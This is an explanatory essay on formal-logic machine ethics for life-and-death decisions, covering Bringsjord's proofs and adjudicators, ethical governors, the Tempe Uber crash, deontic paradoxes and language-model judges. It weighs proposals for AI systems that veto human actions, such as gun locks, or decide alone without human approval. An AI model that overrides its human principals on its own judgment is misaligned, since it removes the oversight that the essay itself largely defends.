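# Formal logic in AI systems that decide life-and-death arguments: reasons and design requirements

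## What does it mean for an AI system to decide a life-and-death argument by logic?

Some researchers want computer programs to settle questions on which lives depend by reasoning in formal logic. A formal logic is a language with an exact grammar and rules that determine which statements follow from which. The program would store the relevant facts, laws and moral principles as sentences in that language and derive its verdict from them. It might conclude, for instance, that a hospital robot may not end a patient's life support, or that a squad may not destroy a building. Selmer Bringsjord's laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute has stated this aim most explicitly and has worked on it since the mid-2000s.

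The work belongs to machine ethics, the study of ethical reasoning by computational systems. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) sorts such systems using a classification by the philosopher James Moor. A fitness tracker may do people good without reasoning about anything. An implicitly ethical system makes ethical decisions only because its designers built it to avoid bad ones. An explicitly ethical system considers right and wrong when it decides, and a full moral agent would also choose its own criteria. The logic-based systems described here are explicitly ethical. People give them their criteria, so whoever develops or deploys them remains responsible for making sure the reasoning is ethical.

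### A proof in four lines

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, imagined an intensive care unit where robots look after patients overnight. One patient depends on life support, which one of the robots has the power to end. A much simplified piece of the reasoning such a robot would need fits into four lines.

| Line | In English | In symbols | What licenses the line |
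|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The patient is on life support, and no human has authorised ending it. | S ∧ N | Premise (a fact) |
| 2 | If no human has authorised ending the life support, ending it is forbidden. | N → F | Premise (a moral principle) |
| 3 | No human has authorised ending the life support. | N | Conjunction elimination, from line 1 |
| 4 | Ending the life support is forbidden. | F | Modus ponens, from lines 2 and 3 |

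Each entry in the third column is a formula, a string of symbols that obeys the grammar of the logic. The letters stand for whole sentences, ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". A premise is a statement that the argument starts from. Each formula after the premises must be derived by an inference rule, a pattern for passing from some formulae to another. Conjunction elimination derives either half of "P and Q" from the whole. Modus ponens derives Q from "if P then Q" and P. Both rules depend only on the shape of the formulae, so a machine can apply them without any information about ventilators. Practical systems need a richer language, with ways to say "every patient" and a separate symbol for "forbidden", which here is part of the sentence that F stands for.

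The four lines form a proof, which is a machine-checkable chain of inference steps, each justified by a stated rule. An argument also has premises, steps and a conclusion, but new information may defeat it. *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues, 2024) treats a proof as a special case of an argument, one in which all the rules are deductive and some of the premises come from a list of axioms fixed beforehand. In the hospital, the ethical code would serve as the axioms.

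An automated reasoner is given lines 1 and 2 and must search for the steps that show whether F follows. The search is trivial for a four-line proof, but with thousands of premises, most of the possible steps don't help answer the question. A proof checker has the easier job of verifying that every step in a finished proof follows its rule. NDL, a language the Rensselaer group used to teach logic, works this way. A student writes a proof like a computer program, and if the steps are correct, running it returns the theorem.

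A checker cannot verify that line 1 is true. Logicians call an argument valid if its steps obey the rules, and sound if its premises are also true. If a doctor signed the authorisation ten minutes ago and nobody recorded it, the robot's proof is still valid, but it gives no good reason to believe the conclusion.

### Adviser, veto or sole decider

The stakes of such a proof depend on how its conclusion is used. If the conclusion goes to a human who then decides, the system is an adviser. If it blocks an action another agent was about to take, the system has a veto. If the system acts on the conclusion without anyone else's approval, it is the sole decider.

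The Rensselaer group's main papers on conflicting arguments describe AI systems that advise humans. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) centers on an adjudicator, an agent that receives competing reports or arguments, returns a verdict, and gives humans a recommendation with its justification. The paper claims that the recommendation is ethically correct only relative to the principles supplied. In a case that the 2024 paper labels "life-and-death", drones and a radar unit inspect a building, and an adjudicator reports to humans whether the people inside pose a threat. An older example, from medicine, is MedEthEx, which *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) cites. The title of the 2005 paper on MedEthEx presents it as a step toward "a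 medical ethics advisor".

The veto has a longer history, which *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces to the roboticist Ronald Arkin. His "ethical governor" suppresses, restricts or alters an autonomous weapon's lethal output until it complies with the laws of war and the rules of engagement. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that such a governor must correctly classify the situation, such as whether a person is a soldier or a civilian, before it can apply any rule. Alan Winfield's "consequence engine" also filters candidate actions, but it first simulates what each would lead to. More recently, *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) wraps an autonomous system in "enforcer" software that holds it to social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules while it runs. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor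 for Safe Decision Control* (2026) describes a governor for robot arms that pairs symbolic rule checks with a running estimate of ethical risk.

An AI system can also veto a human's action. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) proposes AI that controls whether guns can fire, and describes two "confessedly simple" simulations. In the first, the program proves that a would-be killer ought not to fire, because the shot would cut off an innocent person's chance of reaching any future goal. It finds no proof of an exception, so the gun locks. In the second, a human shoots the attacker to save four members of law enforcement. The program leaves that gun unlocked because it can prove that the shot is permitted by the doctrine of double effect, a principle stating when an act with both good and bad effects is permissible. On an Apple laptop, the first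 proof took less than a second and the second took three seconds. A veto is not automatically safe, because if the program had missed the second proof, the rule from the first simulation would have locked the rescuer's gun.

The 2006 hospital comes closest to letting a system decide alone, since its robots themselves give or withhold treatment. But the robots may perform only actions they can prove permissible, and when the automated methods yield no verdict, they must pause and consult human overseers. The hospital was also a worked example, set in what was then the future. So the life-and-death systems named here either advise, veto, or exist only in simulations and invented cases. They are a selection from the field, and other published work may contain stronger claims.

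### From sensor reading to verdict

Textbooks describe an artificial agent as something that computes a function from percepts (what it senses) to actions. In the Rensselaer design automated reasoning computes that function. Sensor data must first become formulae. The reasoner works on them together with its background knowledge, and its conclusion is again a formula, which either passes down to the software that moves a motor or goes to a human as a recommendation. The 2021 adjudication paper puts the central question schematically:

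Γ ∪ Σ ⊢ ρ(a, α, t) ?

Γ is the background knowledge, Σ is the situation, and ⊢ means "proves". The formula ρ(a, α, t) applies an ethical principle to agent a performing action α at time t. In intensive care, Γ might contain general facts about ventilators, Σ might describe the patient's current state, and ρ might test whether ending life support is permissible. A principle usually has several clauses that must all hold, so a sensor report can affect one clause without affecting the others.

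Very different moral theories can be expressed in this form. One version of utilitarianism, for example, becomes the statement that an action is obligatory if and only if it produces more happiness than any other action open to the agent. The formulae are written in what the group calls a cognitive calculus, a logic with symbols for attitudes such as believing or intending. Inference rules alone determine what these symbols mean.

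To get from this scheme to a working machine, the group lays down "Four Steps".

The first is to choose one or more ethical theories and formalise them. The group doesn't favour any candidate, whether utilitarianism, divine-command theory, virtue ethics or another. It requires only that the theory settle how terms such as "obligatory" and "forbidden" apply to actions or states of affairs. The 2006 paper shows how much the outcome depends on this choice. In its example, one robot could end a patient's life support to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists, and a second could delay another patient's expensive pain medication to save money. Bringsjord and colleagues compared four codes. Code J tells the first robot to end the life support, and J* adds that the second should withhold the drug. Code O forbids only the delay of the drug, while O* forbids both acts. The outcome in which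 both patients receive their care can be proved only from O*. People had ranked the outcomes beforehand, and the proof shows which code produces the one they ranked highest, not that O* is the right morality.

The second step is to automate the proofs, which the group does with a reasoner called ShadowProver. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) explains its design as a response to problems with two earlier methods. Both reduce statements about belief or obligation to first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". One treats "believes" as an ordinary predicate, like "is red", which is fast but soon leads to contradictions. The other spells out the whole system of rules inside first-order logic, which is accurate but can be "excruciatingly slow". ShadowProver alternates between calling a first-order prover and applying the special rules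 for attitudes and obligations.

The third step is to build the ethical reasoning into the robot's operating system. It would be quicker to add safeguards on top of the operating system and restrict only the obviously dangerous capabilities, but the group argues that this leaves room for unforeseen unethical behaviour. It prefers an "ethical substrate" inside the operating system that all other code must comply with, and holds that only this guarantees that the chosen theory stays in force. The fourth step is to install the result in a physical robot.

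In the 2021 adjudication paper, Bringsjord and colleagues report that for the simulated attack on a building they completed the first step, partly completed the second and fourth, and did not complete the third. They say they could finish the third without new research by applying methods they have already published. They may be right, but nobody can confirm it from this case, because the substrate was missing.

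### Seven requirements

The Four Steps describe a procedure. What the reasoner at the centre must be capable of is the subject of a separate list, which the group has revised over the years. In plain words, the reasoner must meet these conditions:

1. It withdraws conclusions when new information undermines them.
2. It resolves contradictions where it can, and where it cannot, it goes on reasoning in spite of them.
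3. It grades statements more finely than true, false and unknown, using probabilities or strength levels (ranks for how firmly someone believes a statement).
4. It works with arguments whose inner steps are open to view, so that every conclusion comes with a justification.
5. Its inference rules, deductive or otherwise, are exact enough for a machine to check each use of them.
6. It can reason about what agents know, believe, want, perceive and tell one another.
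7. It can attack undecidable problems, that is, classes of questions for which no program can give the right yes or no in every case.

In the fifth condition, the group requires even an argument from analogy to follow a fixed pattern, so that a machine can certify it in the same way as a use of modus ponens. The machine certifies only that the analogy has the required form, not that it is a good analogy.

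Between 2021 and 2024 the first five conditions changed mostly in wording. The second, for instance, no longer lists particular kinds of contradiction, such as an agent who believes both a statement and its negation. The sixth changed more. In 2021 it covered the mental states of "relevant artificial and human agents" and mentioned emotion. In 2024 it covers the humans whom the AI is to help, and the list includes intention but no longer emotion. The narrower wording does not quite fit the 2024 paper's own building case, where the adjudicator reasons about what drones perceive. The seventh became clearer. On its own, the 2021 text could be read as describing a machine that does what is mathematically impossible. In 2024 Bringsjord and colleagues say that they assume no hypercomputation (computing beyond the reach of any ordinary computer) and want only to solve particular instances of problems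 that have no general solution.

The laboratory also measures rival systems against the list. OSCAR, a pioneering program by the philosopher John Pollock, could withdraw conclusions and rank premises by strength, but Bringsjord and colleagues fault it on the fourth, fifth and sixth conditions. Such comparisons need care, because the people who wrote the list also built the system that does best on it. Answer set programming, a widely used method that computes which sets of statements a collection of rules allows, is designed to give up some expressive power for efficiency. The Rensselaer group says it does not want that trade-off, though an engineer with a hard deadline might.

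### Other approaches

*Reasonable Machines* (Benzmüller and Lomfeld, 2020), a research manifesto, proposes "ethico-legal governors" that surround an opaque AI system and search for a justification of each of its proposed decisions. The governors would build on LogiKEy, a framework that translates many logics into a single more powerful one so that researchers can try out rival formalisations of the same norms. Formal argumentation models how arguments attack one another. In Phan Minh Dung's classic model, arguments have no internal structure, while later frameworks such as ASPIC+ give them premises and inference rules. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* applies a related method to ethics. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) lists work that uses answer set programming and the event calculus,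 a logic of actions and their effects over time, and notes that a system can also learn its ethical rules instead of being given them by a designer. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) uses a language model as the judge instead of a formal prover. The model scores the challenger and the defender in each exchange for logic and for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, and rules that the critique stands, that the rebuttal stands, or that the point remains unresolved.

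## Why would anyone want formal logic to do this?

### Assurance before the robot acts

When Bringsjord and colleagues wrote their 2006 hospital paper, they expected robots to perform surgery and give medication soon, and robots were already reaching the battlefield. They asked how people could know, before such a robot acted, that it would behave ethically and follow the code its overseers had chosen. They proposed that robots perform only actions they can prove permissible in a deontic logic selected by humans. A deontic logic formalises an ethical code, with symbols for what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. They also wanted proof that robots do everything obligatory for them, except where obligations tie or conflict, because a robot could meet the first condition by doing nothing while a patient choked.

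Bringsjord and Giancola (2019) say more bluntly, in their lecture slides *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, that any agent that is powerful, autonomous and intelligent is dangerous. If so, it would be reckless to release one before finding out how it behaves.

The 2006 paper argues for proof over testing because success in any number of trials is compatible with failure in the next one. If a robot completes n independent trials without a harmful act, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n. To push that rate below one in a million, testers need about three million clean trials in conditions that match the ones the robot will meet. A proof that the robot never ends life support without recorded authorisation covers every such case, including combinations of circumstances that nobody thought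 to try.

But the proof covers only what follows from the premises. If the software that reads the authorisation records makes a mistake once in ten thousand readings, a robot with flawless proofs can still go wrong at about that rate, and only testing will reveal the rate. Testers still have to check the components that supply the facts, but they no longer have to sample the reasoning as well, which is a gain. Bringsjord and colleagues are fairly modest about the approach. They speak of maximising the probability of certifiably ethical behaviour, and they don't claim that other approaches must fail.

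One of their supporting points is out of date. In 2006 they could say that machines were unable to work directly with natural language, so nobody could give a robot Isaac Asimov's three laws in English and expect it to conform. Anyone can now give those laws to a language model and get a sensible discussion of them. The point still holds in a narrower form, because nobody has a proof, in advance, of how the model will apply the words.

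This kind of assurance works well for a system that only vetoes, since it needs only to stop acts that fail a test. It is less useful for a system that decides alone, because several acts may be provably permissible at once and the proofs don't necessarily show which is best.

### Ethics already comes in sentences

The proposal works only if ethics can be written down. According to the 2006 paper, ethicists from Aristotle to G. E. Moore have always stated their theories in declarative sentences and reasoned from them. Bringsjord and colleagues repeat the point in the 2021 adjudication paper, arguing that whether an act is obligatory or forbidden depends on which propositions hold, and that logic is the obvious tool for working out what propositions imply. The idea goes back to Leibniz, who hoped that two philosophers in dispute would one day sit down and calculate. The approach doesn't require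 a single ethical theory for everything. A hospital could use a utilitarian rule for doses of painkillers and a duty-based rule for mercy killing.

All this is evidence about how people defend moral conclusions. It doesn't show that they reach good conclusions by inference, and Benzmüller and Lomfeld accept that people often don't. In the models of moral psychology they draw on, an emotional intuition starts the action and the reasons come afterwards. The reasons still matter, in their view, because a legal or moral order holds people to the reasons they give in public. They designed their governors to treat machines the same way. The opaque network supplies the "intuition", and logic supplies the reasons. They would even accept reasons from a second neural network, provided those reasons are coherent and compliant.

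This gives logic a different job from the one the Rensselaer group has in mind. A search for justifications may succeed even when the network based its decision on a bad ground, such as the patient's race. The proof would then show that the decision is defensible without revealing its actual cause.

In the 2021 paper, Bringsjord and colleagues also respond to a more direct objection about emotion: mistreating people is wrong partly because they have feelings, so something without empathy cannot judge it. They agree that artificial agents have no emotions or felt experience, but answer that logic can still capture the structure of emotions, just as a logician can formalise relativity without sharing whatever Einstein felt about simultaneity. When a critic adds that the resulting agents would be ethical "zombies", they accept the label and say they want agents that are precise, rational and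 certifiably correct.

The reply works where emotion contributes information, since "the patient is terrified" can be a premise like any other, but it works less well where emotion directs attention. A nurse who feels uneasy may go back and discover that the patient consented under pressure from a relative, a fact nobody had entered into the system. A person who receives the system's recommendation can still go back and check in this way, but nobody can if the system decides alone.

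### Would a number do better?

Other critics think sentences are the wrong medium because life-and-death choices depend on probabilities. Suppose two patients need the same ventilator. Patient A has a 60 per cent chance of survival with it and 40 per cent without it. Patient B has 50 per cent with it and 10 per cent without. Giving it to A yields 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 expected survivors, and giving it to B yields 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. A reasoner that knew only that A was "likely" to survive on the ventilator, and that B's chances were even, could easily choose A and save fewer lives on average. Hospitals can also check a clinical score, a formula that predicts outcomes from measurements such as blood pressure, against what happened to earlier patients, but there is no comparable way to validate a moral premise.

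But the calculation rests on the assumption that the number of survivors should settle the matter. It doesn't address whether a doctor may take a ventilator away from someone who is already using it. That question requires a principle, and a logic can include the score as one premise among others. The Rensselaer group's version of the doctrine of double effect, the principle from the gun simulations, already includes a numerical requirement that the net good of the act exceed a fixed threshold. Still, the critics are right about many cases. When everyone agrees on the goal and the only uncertainty is about what will happen, a validated score is the better tool, and adding a proof helps little.

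### When the witnesses disagree

The 2021 adjudication paper starts from a practical problem that arises when a machine relies on many sensors and programs, which is that it will receive contradictory reports. For example, one agent reports that a proposition holds, a second reports that it doesn't, and a third recommends believing something else with some likelihood. The decision often can't wait until they agree. Courts and military commanders have always faced this problem, and the adjudicator is meant as their artificial counterpart.

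The reporting agents could vote instead, but votes on connected propositions can contradict each other. Suppose that doctors may withdraw a treatment if and only if the patient refused it and was competent at the time, and that three agents have examined the records.

| | Did the patient refuse? | Was the patient competent? | May doctors withdraw treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
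| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, yet the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. Franz Dietrich and Christian List, whose work the 2021 paper discusses, proved that the problem is general, because no rule for combining judgements can meet a certain set of attractive requirements unless one agent dictates the result. Kenneth Arrow had earlier proved a similar theorem about preferences.

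Bringsjord and colleagues answer that their reporting agents send supporting arguments with their claims, so the adjudicator can set aside a claim whose argument is weaker. They also concede that the adjudicator has essentially the property that makes an agent a "dictator" in Arrow's sense, but they prefer to call it a "philosopher king" because it considers the arguments before it decides.

The first answer is better in principle than in the version they ran. In that version, other things being equal, one claim counts as more reasonable than another if more agents believe it, which is close to voting. Several drones with the same defect could outweigh one working radar. The second answer is candid, but it means the method avoids the paradox by concentrating authority in a single program. That seems tolerable when the program reports to a commander who can ask why it rejected the radar's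 claim, but much harder to accept when the program's verdict fires a weapon.

### Decisions faster than people can confer

Sometimes there is no commander to ask, or no time to ask one. The mass-shooting paper by Bringsjord and colleagues illustrates the lack of time by retelling the El Paso attack as it might have gone. In their version, an AI knows that the rifle is in the attacker's car and what the weapon may be used for. When he tries to position it in the Walmart car park, there is no time for a committee to meet, so the AI rules out self-defence and locks the gun. It has already alerted the Texas Rangers, whose own guns still work when they arrive.

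The two simulations described earlier finished their proofs in three seconds or less. But look at what the program had to know before the clock started. In the paper's definition, one person prevents another from reaching a goal only if four things hold:

1. The first person knows that the other desires the goal and intends to reach it.
2. The first person knows that the other intends an action that will achieve it unless something intervenes.
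3. The first person knows that his or her own action will block the goal.
4. The first person performs that action.

The simulations gave the machine facts like these as formulae. In a real car park, it would have to infer them from cameras and whatever else it could observe, and the quoted times don't include that inference. The paper lists knowledge of the human's intentions as a core requirement for any AI that guards weapons.

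The paper states other limits too. It adds a clause to the doctrine of double effect, under which the agent must prefer that the situation were different and the harmful act unnecessary. Formalising this clause requires hard reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, so the paper leaves it for future work. It also considers weapons with no AI in them, such as the smuggled rifles used in the *Charlie Hebdo* attack in Paris, and replies that AI spread across a "sensor-rich" city could notice armed men in transit and stop them. That may be so, but the proposal then expands from a lock on a gun to the surveillance of a population, and mistaken interventions would do more harm. Against hackers, the paper suggests putting the ethical controls into hardware that nobody can alter, and it admits that the problem needs longer discussion.

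Their most practical example, mentioned almost as an afterthought, is an AI that shuts down a car when it perceives that the driver is over the alcohol limit. Drunk drivers caused more than 10,000 deaths in the United States in 2017. This is a good case for a machine that acts immediately, but it hardly needs formal logic, since the main test compares one measurement with one number. Where speed matters most, people may do better to agree on a narrow rule beforehand than to have a machine weigh arguments on the spot.

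### The crash in Tempe

The Rensselaer group has applied the same reasoning to a real death. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the road was dry and lit by street lights.

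In *Adjudication of Symbolic & Connectionist Arguments in Autonomous-Driving AI*, Giancola, Bringsjord and colleagues (2020) reconstruct the last seconds from the investigators' technical report. The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour.

| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg. |
| About 5.2 | The lidar, a laser scanner, detected her. The system classified her as "Other" and as stationary. |
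| The next 2.5 seconds | The classification switched between "Vehicle" and "Other". |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle and again concluded that she was not moving. |
| 1.5 | It reclassified her as "Unknown" and planned to steer right, because she was now in the car's lane. |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle again and found that it could no longer steer around her. |
| 0.2 | It began to brake. |

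IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* explains that the switching was so harmful because the car treated her as a new object after each change. It discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. In the final second, "action suppression", a feature Uber's engineers had added to avoid unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, held back the brakes. Investigators also found that the design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians, according to Streetsblog California (2019).

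Giancola and colleagues propose to put several automated reasoners and an adjudicator into such a car. In their example, the first of two reasoners argues, as Uber's system did, that the object is stationary, so there will be no collision and no need to brake. The second keeps the history of the object's movement even when the object's label changes. It concludes that the object is moving, that the pedestrian has not perceived the car, and that the car must brake. The first argument has strength level 1, "more likely than not", while the second has level 2, "likely", because it rests on several observations instead of one. The adjudicator therefore follows the second argument.

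ShadowProver produced simplified versions of the two arguments in 0.35 and 0.32 seconds. From these times, the paper estimates that the car would have started to brake with about 4.85 seconds left. At 44 miles per hour, a car covers roughly 95 metres in that time, which is ample room to stop on a dry surface.

The estimate is plausible, but mostly because of the movement history. Any program that had kept that history could have predicted the collision. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber did not say that this software used an adjudicator. The full proofs were also too difficult for the reasoners of the time, so the group ran simplified ones. The example also includes no case in which braking would have been a mistake. Uber had introduced action suppression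 because of false alarms, and an adjudicator that braked whenever the argument for braking was slightly stronger would have the same problem.

### Who is to blame?

As a second benefit, Giancola and colleagues claim that explicit arguments make it clearer after an accident what went wrong and which component was at fault. The Tempe crash only modestly supports this claim, because investigators reconstructed the failure to a fraction of a second from a system that produced no arguments. But they had to infer which assumption led the car to conclude that braking was unnecessary. An argument would have recorded that assumption, which would be useful to engineers and courts.

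Finding the faulty step is easier than finding the person who should be held responsible for it. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her, and it also criticised Uber's inadequate safety culture. Its reports do not assign fault or liability. Prosecutors in Tempe brought no criminal charges against the company, according to Streetsblog California.

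A system that decided by logic could make this worse. If it wrongly withheld a treatment and the patient died, the people involved could each have a decent excuse. The programmer may have implemented the principles correctly, the ethics board may have approved them years before anyone could foresee the case, and the doctor on duty may have had no power to intervene. It makes no sense to punish the program, so responsibility may fall on nobody.

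Defenders can reply that a formal system's decisions are easier to trace than those of most institutions. Somebody selected the ethical code, and somebody else certified the sensor. If the system records who vouched for each premise, investigators at least know where to begin. This helps when someone was negligent in vouching for a premise, but not when every premise was reasonable and the combination was lethal, which is the case the objection is about.

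When a system only advises, the person who accepts its recommendation can answer for it, but only if that person is in a position to judge it. The car in Tempe had a human supervisor, but she was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, according to a Bus & Motorcoach News report on the investigators' findings. A doctor who approves two hundred machine recommendations a day without reading the arguments would be supervising in much the same way.

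### Why not ask a language model?

A hospital could now get a verdict with reasons from a language model in seconds, without translating anything into logical formulas. The case for formal logic therefore depends partly on how much people should trust such verdicts.

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with QuAD, a formal method for scoring arguments. QuAD represents a debate as a graph in which arguments attack or support one another. In this study, every argument starts with a score of 0.5, which supporters raise and attackers lower. An attack multiplies the target's score by one minus the attacker's score, so a single unchallenged attacker reduces an argument from 0.5 to 0.25. If a third argument attacks the attacker, the attacker drops to 0.25 and the original argument recovers to 0.375.

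The researchers used 325 arguments from debates in an online encyclopedia of pro and con arguments and in the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, the text without the graph and asked them to rank the arguments by strength. They then measured how closely each ranking matched QuAD's, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With plain instructions, the models averaged 0.11 on both sets of debates. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, the averages rose to 0.46 for the encyclopedia debates and 0.35 for the play.

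The order of the arguments also affected performance, though it shouldn't have. The researchers shuffled the arguments without changing which attacked which, then retested one model, Llama 3 70B, with the same worked examples. Its score fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the encyclopedia debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. A model whose assessment of an argument depends on where it appears is a poor choice for triage decisions.

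These results support only limited conclusions. The models date from 2024, except for DeepSeek R1, a later reasoning model that did no better overall, and much stronger models have since replaced them. QuAD is also a debatable standard. It starts every argument at 0.5, so a weak argument that nobody attacked outranks a good one that somebody did, and a model that ranked the good one higher would lose marks. The comparison was uneven too, because QuAD received the graph and the models had to infer it. In practice, a formal adjudicator would need someone to extract that structure from ordinary language, and language models are now candidates for doing so.

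A language model already sits in the adjudicator's seat in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, the 2026 system described earlier. The program combines the logic and ethics scores that the model gives each side:

total = (weight of logic × logic score) + (weight of ethics × ethics score)

The weights add up to 1, and a side wins the exchange if its weighted total is ahead by at least a set margin. Suppose the challenger scores 0.8 for logic and 0.4 for ethics, and the defender scores 0.5 and 0.7. The challenger leads by 0.3 if only logic counts, the defender leads by 0.3 if only ethics counts, and they tie if the weights are equal.

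The researchers had an "Empiricist" and a "Supernaturalist" debate whether free will exists, with OpenAI's o4-mini playing both debaters and the judge. They ran ten five-round debates for each setting, always from the same initial beliefs. The Empiricist won when the judge scored only logic and when it scored logic and duty-based ethics together, but the Supernaturalist won when the judge scored only the ethics, even though the arguments were similar.

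The designers intended this reversal, so it doesn't prove that language models are fickle. Changing the ethical code also changed the verdict in the 2006 hospital, which used formal logic. But a reviewer can find the premise that changed the result in a formal proof, whereas the language model's result depends on scores whose origin is obscure. The paper also concedes that setting a weight to zero doesn't remove the values the model absorbed in training. That is a good reason to want explicit premises and steps that a machine can check. It doesn't show that a logical adjudicator would decide more wisely, because neither study tested one on the same cases. The closest either came to a decision about someone's life was the fictional murder trial in *Twelve Angry Men*, where the models only ranked the jurors' arguments.

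### Should the system ever decide alone?

Many people think it offends human dignity for a machine to kill someone because it has proved a formula, even if the premises are true and the reasoner never fails. No person has considered whether that individual should die, and the victim, treated as an entry in a calculation, has nobody to plead with.

Defenders of automation may answer that human killing is often no better. An officer who approves a strike from a list of coordinates may not think about anyone in particular, whereas a formal argument must at least include a reason why the act is permissible. And if machines made fewer mistakes, insisting on human judgement would lead to avoidable deaths. Both points have force, but the second is about outcomes, while the objection is about what people owe to those they kill. The Rensselaer group cannot easily dismiss the objection, because it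 has accepted that its agents may be zombies. The objection applies fully to a system that kills on its own authority, less to one that only withholds a weapon, and hardly at all to an adviser whose human reader actually thinks the case over.

Most of the reasons for using formal logic require only a system that advises. It can give a reasoned ruling to someone faced with conflicting reports, a record to investigators, and premises to dispute to people who distrust a language model's scores. The wish for assurance also supports letting the system veto acts that fail the test. Only the shortage of time is a reason to let a machine act without anyone's approval, and in the clearest examples, the drunk driver and the pedestrian in the road, people can settle the rule long before the emergency. This is harder when the emergency is both sudden and morally unclear, such as when a system has to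 guess the intentions of a gunman in a crowd from camera footage. The need for speed is greatest in such cases, but the premises of any proof are also least reliable.

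## What must the logic be able to say?

The four-line hospital proof used propositional logic, the simplest formal logic, in which letters stand for whole sentences. First-order logic also lets us name individual things, ascribe properties to them, state that two names refer to the same thing, and generalise with "all" and "some". The Rensselaer group still considers it too weak for life-and-death arguments, because these depend on what people believe and intend, and on what they ought to do. The argument for this view starts with two failures of first-order logic, one in handling belief and one in handling duty.

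### The caretaker at the desk

Suppose a drone operator watches a man sitting at a desk and takes him for a fighter. The man is in fact the building's caretaker. A designer who wants to stay within first-order logic can treat "believes" as an ordinary relation between a person and a claim:

1. Believes(operator, fighter(man at the desk)). This is a premise.
2. Man at the desk = caretaker. This is also a premise.
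3. Believes(operator, fighter(caretaker)). This follows from lines 1 and 2 by swapping equals.

First-order logic lets anyone replace a name with another name for the same thing. If the man at the desk is the caretaker and weighs 80 kilos, then the caretaker weighs 80 kilos. The same replacement can give a false result when applied to beliefs. An operator may believe that the man at the desk is a fighter and that the caretaker is harmless, without knowing they are the same man. The program would then infer that the operator believes the caretaker is a fighter. If a designer adds the true premise that the operator does not believe this, the program has a contradiction. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including that the strike is permitted and that it is forbidden.

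Line 3 is true in one sense, since the operator has a false belief about the man who is the caretaker. But investigators would want to know whether the operator fired at someone he took for a fighter or knowingly fired at a caretaker, and this formalisation does not distinguish the two cases.

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord derive the same kind of contradiction from a murder case. An agent knows that the killer is whoever owns the knife, but does not know that the killer is Moe, who owns it. The paper concludes that a logic must represent attitudes with intensional operators, inside which a prover cannot freely replace one term with another for the same thing. ("Knows" is as much an intensional operator as "intends" is, although "intensional" looks like "intentional".) ShadowProver replaces each statement about an attitude with a single opaque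 letter before it calls a first-order prover, so the first-order prover has no names inside the statement to swap.

### A duty to kill gently

Duties fail in a different way. Standard deontic logic adds one operator to propositional logic, O, for "it is obligatory that". "Forbidden" then means "obligatory that not", and "permitted" means "not forbidden". Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, list the principles that govern O:

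- **Axiom K:** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and p ought to be, then q ought to be.
- **Axiom D:** ¬(Op ∧ O¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- **Necessitation:** if p is a theorem, so is Op.

In 1984 the philosopher James Forrester published an example, now known as the gentle murder paradox, in which seemingly harmless rules of standard deontic logic conflict with three sensible premises. Let k stand for "Smith kills Jones" and g for "Smith kills Jones gently".

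| Line | Formula | In English | What licenses the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O¬k | Smith ought not to kill Jones. | Premise |
| 2 | k → Og | If Smith kills Jones, he ought to do it gently. | Premise |
| 3 | k | Smith kills Jones. | Premise |
| 4 | Og | Smith ought to kill Jones gently. | Modus ponens, from 2 and 3 |
| 5 | g → k | Killing gently is killing. | True by meaning, so it counts as a theorem |
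| 6 | O(g → k) | It ought to be that killing gently is killing. | Necessitation, from 5 |
| 7 | Og → Ok | If Smith ought to kill gently, he ought to kill. | Axiom K and modus ponens, from 6 |
| 8 | Ok | Smith ought to kill Jones. | Modus ponens, from 4 and 7 |

Line 8 contradicts line 1 by axiom D. Premises like line 2 are common in law, which often forbids an act and then prescribes what people must do if they commit it. Logicians call such duties contrary-to-duty obligations. A system that advises on war or emergency medicine will regularly encounter them, since somebody has often broken a rule before the system is consulted.

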